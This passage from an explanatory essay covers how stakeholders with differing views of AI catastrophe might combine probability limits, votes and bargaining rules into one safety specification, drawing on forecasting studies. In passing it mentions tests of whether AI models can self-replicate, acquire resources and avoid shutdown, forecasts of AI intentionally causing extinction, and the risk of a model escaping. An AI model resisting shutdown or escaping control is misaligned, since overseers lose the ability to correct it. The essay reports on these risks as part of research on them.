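Yann LeCun, another prominent computer scientist, disagrees with Yampolskiy on nearly every relevant point. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep pace. For example, he expects personal AI assistants to block hostile AIs' attempts to manipulate people, much as spam filters block junk email. Yet Koçak and colleagues found that the two men's values don't conflict, since both regard extinction as unacceptable.

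LeCun and Yampolskiy could therefore sign the same specification, with extinction as *C* and, say, one in a million as *e*, even though they would expect opposite results from the verifier.

Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, argues that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disputes whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that people were trying to measure, though he doesn't dispute her measurements. More data wouldn't settle their disagreement, and if someone asked them to specify "serious damage to human relationships", they couldn't agree on a definition.

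Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dalio disagree about both facts and values. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the disruption will correct itself. Evidence could settle those questions, but not their disagreement about what society owes the people who lose from a change that is good on average.

The separation isn't complete. A verifier calculates the probability under a world model *M*, so LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree about *M*. One option is to require a proof that holds under both models. In practice, the outcome would then depend on the more pessimistic model, and LeCun could reasonably object to taking precautions against something he considers far-fetched. Yampolskiy might also be dissatisfied, because he argues that formal verification can never reach certainty for a system that modifies itself.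 A probability limit above zero doesn't require certainty, but his point that there is no second chance is a good reason to set the limit very low.

According to SCAI, opinions about AI harms differ on severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability. Probability and recoverability are mostly questions of fact, while severity is largely a question of value. Time sensitivity is both, because people disagree about when a harm will come and how much a harm in 2300 should matter today.

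### How much of the dispute is about values?

Koçak and colleagues tried to measure this by using several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured many of the leading figures in AI. The models broke each argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments, found nothing invented and had reservations about four. The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreement, the premise that would have to change before the rest could.

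Causal claims made up 40% of the roots in an average pair, and forecasts made up 26%. Evaluations made up only 11%, less than their share of the premises. The debate about jobs was similar, and forecasts alone made up nearly half of its roots. Values and definitions came up more often than expected only in the debate about human relationships, and that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

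The researchers' method reconstructs missing premises from the rest of the argument, and the speaker had never stated about 43% of the evaluative premises it found. This is a reasonable defence against the objection that the method misses values people leave unsaid.

The choice of debates is a more serious problem. Nearly everybody thinks extinction is bad, so a comparison of arguments about extinction will turn up few conflicts over values. People who think the catastrophe is discrimination, dictatorship, or a cure that was never developed are having a different argument, and the comparison mostly leaves them out. The finding is good evidence that values are a small part of the dispute once people have agreed which catastrophe they are discussing, but weak evidence about how they would choose one.

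### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

In the best-known attempt to find the source of the factual disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 AI sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, forecast and argue with each other for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

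The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe very narrowly, as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years, beginning before 2100, in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A war that killed nine in ten people would not count if the survivors rebuilt within 10,000 years, and neither would a permanent world dictatorship with a healthy economy.

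The median sceptic initially gave this a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Persuasion explained little of even that small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen next. Sceptics expected slow adoption and a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and thought it would be very hard to kill everybody without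 advanced robots. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to forecast anything.

The researchers had hoped to find cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Blake, the sceptic, was at 0.2%, and "Yael", a concerned participant, was at 22.9%. If the tests found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so their disagreement would grow. If not, Yael would drop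 to 19.4%. The answer would close about 5% of their gap on average, weighting each result by how likely the two thought it was.

Some evidence would move people's estimates of the risk in opposite directions. The researchers asked what participants would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. "Vincent", in the concerned group, put the risk of catastrophe at 60% in that case and about 14% otherwise, reasoning that an AI that can do so much for the economy can probably also do great harm. "Stella", in the same group, put it at 1% with such growth and about 20% without it, on the grounds that the growth would mean humans had learned to control powerful AI. Seeing such growth would therefore widen their disagreement. Across both groups, ten people thought fast growth would be a bad sign, eight thought it would be a good sign, and four thought it would make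 no difference.

### When the question changed

The two groups were much closer on a broader question. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a cluster of bad outcomes that included extinction, AI halving the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability for such an outcome over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. This question had both a broader definition and a much longer time span, so the closer figures don't show that the groups had agreed all along and were only using different definitions. The study also has figures for the broad definition up to 2100, which can be used to separate the effects of the two changes.

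| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 to 1 |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 to 1 |

Changing the definition alone greatly reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates but widened the gap in percentage points. That gap narrowed only when the researchers extended the deadline. The concerned group thought that a disaster, if it came, would come this century, and gave only 3% to the period from 2100 to 2200 and 1% to the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12% and 20% to those periods, which brought their total close to the concerned group's.

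The two groups also worried about different events. The concerned group's median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, against 0.02% for the sceptics. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about human misuse of AI causing a collapse in well-being, at 4% against 2%. Going by the medians, a specification covering only extinction this century would include a little under half of the risk the concerned group saw before 2100, and less than a hundredth of what the sceptics saw.

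These are all medians from groups of 11, so replacing one or two recruits could have changed them noticeably. They also don't add up, since the sceptics' medians for the three periods sum to nearly 40% rather than 30%.

The study also contains some disagreement about values, which its designers weren't looking for. They asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the sceptical group, and three sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that they wouldn't necessarily mind if it happened. For anyone who regards gradual loss of control as the catastrophe, that remark is more alarming than the 405 years between the medians. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of high costs, a collective decision or something else. Rosenberg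 and colleagues didn't count this among the bad outcomes, but a techno-optimist might.

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the forecast. Suppose each group treated its own median as the probability that AI as a whole causes an existential catastrophe. With a limit of 1%, the sceptics would let AI development continue and the concerned group would stop it. With a limit of 0.1%, both would stop it despite the 167-fold difference between their medians, because the sceptics' 0.12% is also too high. The sceptics might accept a limit that strict, since many of them found their own forecasts worrying. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

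### Newer panels

The 2023 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Participants made them within weeks of GPT-4's release, and forecasters of that period badly underestimated the progress that followed. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check on its 2022 tournament. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve, and the experts' estimates were also far too low. That is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, including the sceptics', but it doesn't show whether the 0.12% estimate was too low, since someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everybody.

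The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a good deal of doubt would remain even if the experts all agreed.

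The panel's survey of May and June 2026 tests more cleanly how much the definition matters, because it used several definitions with the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, also by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100 these figures rise to 2% and 10%. The same experts can therefore seem alarmed or sceptical depending on how large an event they are asked about.

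The panel's median superforecaster gave the smaller kind of event a 70% chance, higher than the experts did, which goes against the usual picture of experts as more worried than generalists. Superforecasters may have doubted extinction in 2023, but they think AI will probably be involved in something very bad. Respondents mostly expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

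Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no further measures. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 18% for concentration of power, with overlapping margins of error.

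Concentrated power scores so high partly because the definition of catastrophe includes it. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech lists "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", the total abolition of rights and a total surveillance state. A dictatorship that killed no one would score zero on a scale that counted only deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the items may not be equally bad, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also can't tell which kind of harm each expert had in mind, so some of the 18% may be about dictatorship and some about financial losses.

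The financial thresholds are even harder to reconcile. Saeri and colleagues' scale and the Forecasting Research Institute's question both use $100 billion, but the implied value per victim is $100,000 on the scale and $2 billion in the question, which pairs that sum with 50 deaths. This is a 20,000-fold difference, compared with a fivefold difference between SB 53 and OpenAI's higher threshold. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that every year and so would have counted as catastrophic before the survey began.

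These averages do not show a consensus. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%, followed by concentrated power with 24%. The experts study AI risk, many were volunteers, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

A single percentage may be the wrong way to express such judgements. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not chance, and illustrates the difference with a die. One face has a star, and three others may or may not have one. The probability of rolling a star is then at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. If a specification's limit is 1/3, the die passes on the lower figure and fails on the higher one. Two stakeholders can agree about what they know and still reach opposite verdicts, because choosing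 between the two figures is a value judgement about who should bear the consequences of ignorance.

### What the public thinks

Members of the public in the 2026 panel put the chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 35%, roughly half the experts' figure. But these estimates don't measure how much risk people will accept. Someone who thinks a disaster unlikely may still want a stricter limit than an expert who thinks it probable but considers AI worth the risk.

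The insurer AXA surveyed 23,000 members of the public in 18 countries and about 3,600 experts in 57 for its *Future Risks Report 2025*. According to a summary by the World Academy of Art and Science, AI and big data rank fourth, behind climate change, geopolitical instability and cybersecurity threats. The ranking doesn't show whether respondents were thinking of extinction, unemployment or surveillance, so it is little help in writing *C*.

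Some audiences give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the median estimate among the 89 who completed both surveys was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about that book, so they were not a random sample. The question also combined extinction with loss of power, which the 2023 study kept separate.

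## Ways to combine different limits into one specification

Stakeholders who define catastrophe differently may still have to live with the same AI system. They need a rule that combines their outcome sets and probability limits into one specification. Call stakeholder *i*'s outcome set $C_i$ and probability limit $e_i$, and assume for simplicity that they all accept the same world model *M*.

### Forbidding everything that anyone calls catastrophic

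The most cautious rule pools all the outcome sets and applies the strictest limit to the result:

$$P_M(C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_n) \le \min(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

A system that passes this test satisfies every stakeholder, without their having to agree on what a catastrophe is. Every outcome in $C_1$ is also in the union, so $C_1$ cannot be more probable than the union, and the strictest limit is no higher than $e_1$. The same holds for every other stakeholder.

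The union rule is often stricter than anyone asked for. Suppose a hospital wants the yearly chance of a local power cut to be below 1 in 100, and a ministry wants the chance of a national grid collapse to be below 1 in a million. The rule would also require the chance of a local power cut to be below 1 in a million, which no grid can achieve. An easy fix is to keep each stakeholder's definition of catastrophe $C_i$ with its own limit $e_i$, and require $P_M(C_i) \le e_i$ for each stakeholder.

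The repair doesn't help when preventing one party's catastrophe causes another's. If supply falls far short of demand, a grid controller can save the national grid by cutting off a city. The ministry's outcome set contains the collapse of the grid, and the city's contains being cut off. In a severe shortage, one or the other will happen whatever the controller does. If the chance of such a shortage is 1 in 1,000 per year, the union of the two sets is at least that probable under every controller. If each party sets a separate limit of 1 in 10,000, at least one limit will be exceeded, because the two probabilities add up to at least 1 in 1,000. To meet both limits, the operator would have to make shortages rarer, for example by paying for more reserve power.

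The union rule also gives every listed stakeholder a veto. Adding a person can only enlarge the pooled set or lower the limit, so someone who thinks that any decision made by a machine is a catastrophe could block the system on their own. In practice, whoever draws up the list would hold a lot of the power.

### Mixtures that everyone accepts

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) looks for agreement by combining several options in fixed proportions. For instance, a company might send 90% of its traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a very robust fallback. This mixture might satisfy people who would reject either model alone.

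In their model, stakeholder *i* gives each option *j* a score $u_i(j)$ between 0 and 1 and has an acceptability threshold $\tau_i$. If option *j* has share $x_j$ in the mixture, the stakeholder accepts whenever the average score is high enough:

$$x_1 u_i(1) + x_2 u_i(2) + \dots + x_m u_i(m) \ge \tau_i$$

Choo and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders and three options. The table uses their numbers, with names invented to make the example easier to follow. The mixture runs the fast mode 25% of the time, the audited mode 60% and the cautious mode 15%.

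| Stakeholder | Fast mode | Audited mode | Cautious mode | Threshold | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Regulator | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Residents | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single mode is acceptable to everyone. The regulator and the residents reject the fast mode, the residents reject the audited mode, and the company and the regulator reject the cautious mode. Everyone accepts the mixture. For the residents, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.32.

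Any acceptable mixture here needs all three modes. Without the cautious mode, the residents never get above 0.2, and without the audited mode, the regulator never gets above 0.5. The fast mode compensates the company, which exactly meets its threshold under the audited mode and would otherwise fall below it if the cautious mode got any share.

Mixing can also fail. In another of their examples, two stakeholders each score their own favourite option 1 and the other's favourite 0, and both have a threshold of 0.6. Each needs their favourite chosen at least 60% of the time, which adds up to 120%, so no mixture satisfies both.

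Stakeholders don't have to state their scores. They only answer yes or no to mixtures that an algorithm proposes. When someone says no, the algorithm searches for that person's limit. For example, the residents reject the audited mode and accept the cautious one, so the algorithm can propose mixtures of the two with 50% of the cautious mode (yes), then 25% (yes), 12.5% (yes) and 6.25% (no), and continue until it locates the turning point at 12.5%. A few such turning points determine the residents' inequality. The algorithm then finds a mixture that satisfies every inequality found so far and proposes it to the remaining stakeholders. It stops when everyone accepts, or when no mixture can satisfy all the inequalities, which proves that no solution exists.

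If no mixture of *m* options meets everyone's demands, some group of at most *m* stakeholders is enough to prove it. In a dispute over three modes with 10,000 residents, the algorithm could identify three or fewer parties whose demands are incompatible. Choo and colleagues then recommend changing the options, for example by adding safeguards, because further searching would not find a mixture.

A natural fallback is to please as many stakeholders as possible. Choo and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard even if everyone's scores are known, so no known fast method works in every case.

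They also assume that people answer honestly, although people can gain by bluffing. If scores can be finer than the tenths in the example, the residents could pretend that their threshold is 0.38. A solution would still exist, but it would have to run the cautious mode at least 22.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. If they claimed 0.4, there would be no solution. Each stakeholder therefore has a reason to exaggerate, but if they all do, they may get a proof that agreement is impossible when it isn't.

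### Averaging over a catastrophe

In the example with three modes, somebody objects to whichever mode is running. The residents spend 85% of the time under modes they would reject as a permanent arrangement. That may be tolerable if the mode changes every hour and the harms are small. But if a single draw permanently decided which system a country gets, the residents would have an 85% chance of being stuck with one they rejected.

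People who already accept probability limits have less reason to object to a lottery over systems. Let a stakeholder's score for an option be 1 minus the probability of a catastrophe under that option, and let the threshold be $1 - e_i$. The stakeholder then accepts a mixture exactly when its overall probability of catastrophe is at most $e_i$, which is the same as the basic guarantee. Someone who tolerates a 1 in a million chance of disaster has already agreed to a gamble, and the lottery only adds another source of chance.

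Others think some options should be red lines, prohibited outright. The model can represent these stakeholders by scoring the forbidden option 0 and every other option 1, and setting their threshold at 1, so that they reject any mixture that includes the forbidden option. But then no mixture can satisfy both them and a stakeholder who needs that option.

When models share traffic, averaging their risks can also understate the risk. If a model does harm one request at a time, sending it 10% fewer requests cuts a small risk by about 10%. But if the danger is that someone steals the model or that it escapes, most of the risk may be there as soon as the model runs at all, and sending 10% of requests to the fallback hardly reduces it. The average is exactly right for the single draw, which is probably the kind of lottery people would find hardest to accept.

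The method also needs precise and consistent answers. A person can say whether a 15% share of the cautious mode is enough, but few could reliably tell a risk of 1 in a million from a risk of 2 in a million. Choo and colleagues leave noisy judgements to future work.

### Consent without unanimity

Many institutions settle disagreements by voting, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests developing similar processes for AI. However, the result can depend on the voting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots. They also cite Arrow's theorem (1951), which concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one group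 ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, then one voter must be a dictator.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit, which is closer to the question people face when they write a safety specification. The answer can be all of the options, some or none. They call this collective consent. Each voter ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. Society can then withhold consent from an option because too few people accept it, because it burdens a minority disproportionately, or because something decisively better is available. If the options are possible outcomes, the ones that fail to get consent could form the outcome set *C*, although somebody would still have to choose *e*.

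The simplest rule is to permit an option if at least a fixed share of the voters accept it:

$$\frac{\text{number who accept the option}}{\text{number of voters}} \ge \alpha$$

Dong and colleagues prove that, under some mild conditions, this is the only kind of rule that judges each option without looking at the others. Its weakness is that it treats all objections alike. An option that seven out of ten voters find acceptable passes at any α up to 70%, even if the other three consider it the worst on the list and are the only people who live next to the plant.

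To protect such groups, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Under their Disapproval Veto Core, a group *S* can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it:

$$\frac{\text{options that all of } S \text{ prefer}}{\text{all options}} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}$$

With ten voters and ten options, three like-minded objectors can block an option if they prefer more than 70% of the options (1 − 3/10) to it. They prefer nine options to their lowest-ranked one and eight to their second-lowest, so they can block both, whatever the other seven voters want. They can't block their third-lowest, because they prefer only seven options to it, which is exactly 70%.

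This protection has gaps. If all ten voters find every option unacceptable but agree on which is the least bad, that option survives because no voter prefers another. The result also depends on who writes the list. If someone adds ten absurd options that the three objectors like even less, the objectors now prefer nine of the 20 options (45%) to one of the two they used to block, and eight (40%) to the other. Both options then survive, even though nobody has changed their mind.

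The Approval-Weighted Veto Core fixes the first of these problems. It compares the objectors with the number of people who accept the option, written $s_c$, instead of with the whole electorate:

$$\frac{|S|}{s_c} > 1 - \frac{\text{options that all of } S \text{ prefer}}{\text{all options}}$$

When the people who reject an option outnumber those who accept it, the left side is greater than 1 and the condition always holds. A majority can therefore block anything it finds unacceptable, while a smaller group still has to show that the option is near the bottom of its list. If nobody accepts an option, the rule blocks it automatically.

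The table shows how many of the ten options a group can block when its members rank them identically and find them all unacceptable, while everyone else finds them all acceptable.

| Like-minded objectors out of ten | Simple 50% rule | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

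The approval-weighted version gives minorities considerable power. One objector in ten can block an option that the other nine are happy with, though one in a thousand could not block any of the ten options. It also avoids a strange result of the Disapproval Veto Core, where an option blocked by a minority can come back when more people who dislike it join the vote. If the newcomers don't share the original group's ranking, they weaken its veto by making it a smaller share of the electorate. In the approval-weighted version, the option stays blocked because the newcomers don't change the number of people who accept it.

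To exclude clearly inferior options, Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs. A voter counts for A over B if they accept only A, or if they reject both but prefer A. An option survives if it can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. They call the surviving options the disapproval Smith set. If all ten voters accept A and nine accept B, A wins by one vote to none and B is excluded.

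This makes sense for choosing between medical treatments, but it's a poor way to define a catastrophe. An outcome that nine people in ten can accept doesn't become catastrophic when somebody thinks of one that all ten can accept. The tests of support and minority protection seem more useful for an outcome set.

### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five datasets:

- CoVal has 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable.
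- The synthetic data consist of 600 computer-generated elections.
- The political data come from nine surveys about real elections.
- The kidney data have 60 cases based on a survey about who should get a donated kidney.
- The Moral Machine data have 60 cases based on people's choices in dilemmas for self-driving cars.

The simple 50% rule sometimes allowed an option that a cohesive minority could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core. This happened in 50 of the 319 CoVal cases, 115 of the synthetic elections and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, but never in the political or Moral Machine data.

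The Disapproval Veto Core had the opposite problem. In 52 CoVal cases and in every political, kidney and Moral Machine case, it permitted at least one option that fewer than half of the voters accepted. In the typical political survey, only 4% of voters accepted the least popular option it permitted.

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake in any dataset, which was expected because Dong and colleagues had already proved that it can't. The experiments are more informative about the other rules, which often go wrong on realistic data.

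In CoVal, 175 cases contained an option that everyone accepted, as did all 60 cases in the Moral Machine data. In these cases, the approval-weighted rule usually also permitted other options. Adding the pairwise comparison removed those options but left very little choice. In the kidney data, it often left only about one option in a hundred.

None of the datasets is about catastrophes or probability limits. CoVal comes closest, because people said directly whether an AI's response was unacceptable. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, the researchers used estimates of each voter's preferences to calculate which options that voter would accept, so those failure rates depend partly on how they did the calculation.

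### Bargaining, and what ARIA paid for

People whose goals can't be reconciled may have to compromise. In October 2024, ARIA invited proposals for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to such conflicts, along with tools for public deliberation and for finding out how much risk a society will accept. It offered £3.4 million for two to six teams for up to 18 months. Dalrymple's original thesis for the programme had explained that this work was needed because a method for making AI systems obey any specification is itself a risk if the people affected had no say in the specification.

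ARIA chose six social-science teams. One, led by Markus Brill, works on aggregating safety preferences and produced the paper on collective consent. ARIA also supported the work on mixtures. In the programme's current thesis, Ammann still treats how to aggregate preferences as an open challenge, including when nobody fully knows the stakeholders' attitudes to risk. However, this part of the programme no longer takes proposals. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, more than six times what it set aside for all six teams.

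The best-known bargaining rule is the Nash solution, after the mathematician John Nash. Each party has a fallback $d_i$, the value of what it gets if the talks fail. The rule picks the agreement *x* that maximises the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks:

$$\max_x \; (U_1(x) - d_1)(U_2(x) - d_2) \cdots (U_n(x) - d_n)$$

The Nash bargaining solution can select one of the many mixtures that Choo and colleagues' three stakeholders would accept. If each party's fallback is its acceptability threshold, the solution is to run the fast mode about 22% of the time, the audited mode 62% and the cautious mode 16%. When no mixture meets every threshold, there is no Nash solution.

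Nash bargaining can give a party less because it is cautious. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two parties divide a pie. One values a share *x* at *x*, and the other, who is risk-averse, values a share *y* at $\sqrt{y}$. If both get nothing when they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives the risk-averse party a third of the pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, under which both parties get the same fraction of their maximum possible gain in utility, gives that party 38%. Dividing a pie isn't the same as limiting a catastrophe, but the people who want a safety specification are often the more cautious party, so a rule that penalises caution needs a good justification.

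The fallbacks matter even more. Suppose a company and the public are dividing 100 points, and each values a point equally. If both have a fallback of zero, they get 50 each. If the company would get 60 points by releasing its model without an agreement, while the public would get nothing, the Nash solution gives the company 80 and the public 20. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) doesn't consider the choice of fallback a significant assumption, because estimating its value is much like estimating the value of any other option. That's a fair point about measurement, but in politics, laws can change the fallback itself. A law that forbids release without an agreement would reduce the company's fallback to zero and restore the even split, so whoever decides what happens without an agreement also decides much of how the points are divided.

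Other formulas protect the party that is worst off. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) lists several, including maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score is highest:

$$\max_a \; \min_i \; U_i(a)$$

This requires comparing one person's score with another's, which the mixture method avoids. It also gives a lot of power to anyone who scores every option close to zero, whether out of real distress or as a tactic.

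Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, have a more basic objection to the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which is that neither can be understood as choosing what a society with consistent preferences over gambles would like best. They prefer to scale each person's utilities from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best, and add them up.

When a specification adds up people's scores, the choice of scale can decide whether someone lives or dies. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five children. Under plan X, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under plan Y, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two plans, each of the four scores X as 1 and Y as 0, and X wins by four points to one. If the scale also covers plans in which each of the others dies, losing one toy barely lowers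 a child's score, and Y wins by nearly five points to four. Such a specification therefore has to measure scores against the worst possible outcomes, including those that nobody is proposing.

Even then, small gains for many people can outweigh a death. If the extra toy is worth 0.001 on the scale, plan X scores higher again when more than 1,000 children get one. Adding a probability limit would prevent that but would bring back the dispute over where to set the limit.

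### Curves in place of single limits

ARIA's call also asked for ways to find out a society's risk curve, here the allowed frequency of accidents with at least a given number of deaths. Each stakeholder could draw one, and the combined specification could follow whichever curve is lowest at each size *N*:

$$F(N) = \min(F_1(N), \dots, F_n(N))$$

Suppose a regulator would allow an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100 years and one with at least 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. A residents' group would allow them once in 1,000 years and once in 10,000 years, respectively. The combined curve allows the smaller accident once in 1,000 years and the larger one once in 100,000 years. This is much less wasteful than the union rule, which would limit both to once in 100,000 years.

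Curves work only for harms that everyone counts in the same unit, so a curve for deaths leaves out a bloodless dictatorship. The conflict between remedies can also return. Cutting off a city to save the grid may kill a few people who depend on medical equipment at home, while a national collapse might kill thousands. The regulator's strict limit on large accidents and the residents' strict limit on small ones can then combine into a curve that no controller can meet. Because the lowest curve sets the limit at each size, a single person who draws a line near zero decides for everyone. Using the median at each size would prevent that, but a minority living next to the hazard could then be overruled every time.

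### Who gets counted

All of these rules start from a list of stakeholders, but changing the list affects them differently. Under the union rule and the mixture method, every person added gets a veto. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, newcomers can dilute the power of those already there, so a town could lose its protection if the whole country joined the vote. For example, three like-minded objectors in a group of ten can block two options out of ten, but if 20 people from elsewhere join, the same three can block none.

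In Nash bargaining, a party can gain influence by splitting in two. If a company and a regulator want to move a policy to opposite ends of a scale, and each gets zero utility if they fail to agree, they settle in the middle. If the company splits into two subsidiaries with the same interests, and each bargains as a separate party, the result moves to two-thirds of the way from the regulator's end to the company's.

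Some of those affected can't answer questions. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals might need dedicated representatives. People who haven't been born yet would need them too, and they have the most to lose from extinction. When there are too many stakeholders to ask, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect or appoint others to speak for them. A sample works reasonably well for estimating what share of a population accepts something, but it is risky for rules that require unanimity, because it may leave out the one person with an incompatible demand.

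Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use "stakeholder" for everyone a system affects, which often includes the general public. They accept that some groups may deserve more weight on a particular question, but want the weights decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody would have to choose the council's members, and choosing them by vote would require a list of voters. In practice, a parliament or another existing institution has to settle the first list, and a specification that rests on it may lose support if the membership later changes.

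## Why an agreed specification does not stay agreed

Stakeholders who agree on a specification can later disagree about it for several unrelated reasons. One of them may become stricter, or newcomers may join. Majority votes can cycle through the same options even when nobody changes their mind. New kinds of harm can appear, and companies usually have a reason to want looser limits on what they do. Each problem needs a different remedy, and most remedies have drawbacks.

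### One stakeholder becomes stricter

In the earlier example of a system with three modes, the company, the regulator and the residents all accepted a mixture that ran the fast mode 25% of the time, the audited mode 60% and the cautious mode 15%. Suppose an accident in another country makes the residents raise their threshold from 0.3 to 0.4. This is the smallest possible increase on Choo and colleagues' scale of tenths, but it leaves no mixture that everyone accepts.

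To see why, let *f*, *a* and *c* be the shares of the fast, audited and cautious modes, which add up to 1. The three conditions then become quite simple:

- **Residents:** they score the cautious mode 1 and the other two 0.2, so the mixture's score is 0.2 + 0.8*c*.
- **Company:** it accepts if *f* + 0.6*a* + 0.2*c* ≥ 0.6, which is the same as *f* ≥ *c*.
- **Regulator:** it accepts if 0.2*f* + *a* + 0.5*c* ≥ 0.7, which is the same as 3*a* ≥ 5*f* + 2*c*.

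The residents want *c* to be as large as possible. But the company needs *f* to be at least *c*, and the regulator then needs 3*a* to be at least 7*c*. Adding up the shares gives

$$1 = f + a + c \ge c + \tfrac{7}{3}c + c = \tfrac{13}{3}c$$

So *c* is at most 3/13, or about 23%, and the residents' score is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/13 = 5/13, or about 0.385. A threshold of 0.4 would require the cautious mode to run 25% of the time.

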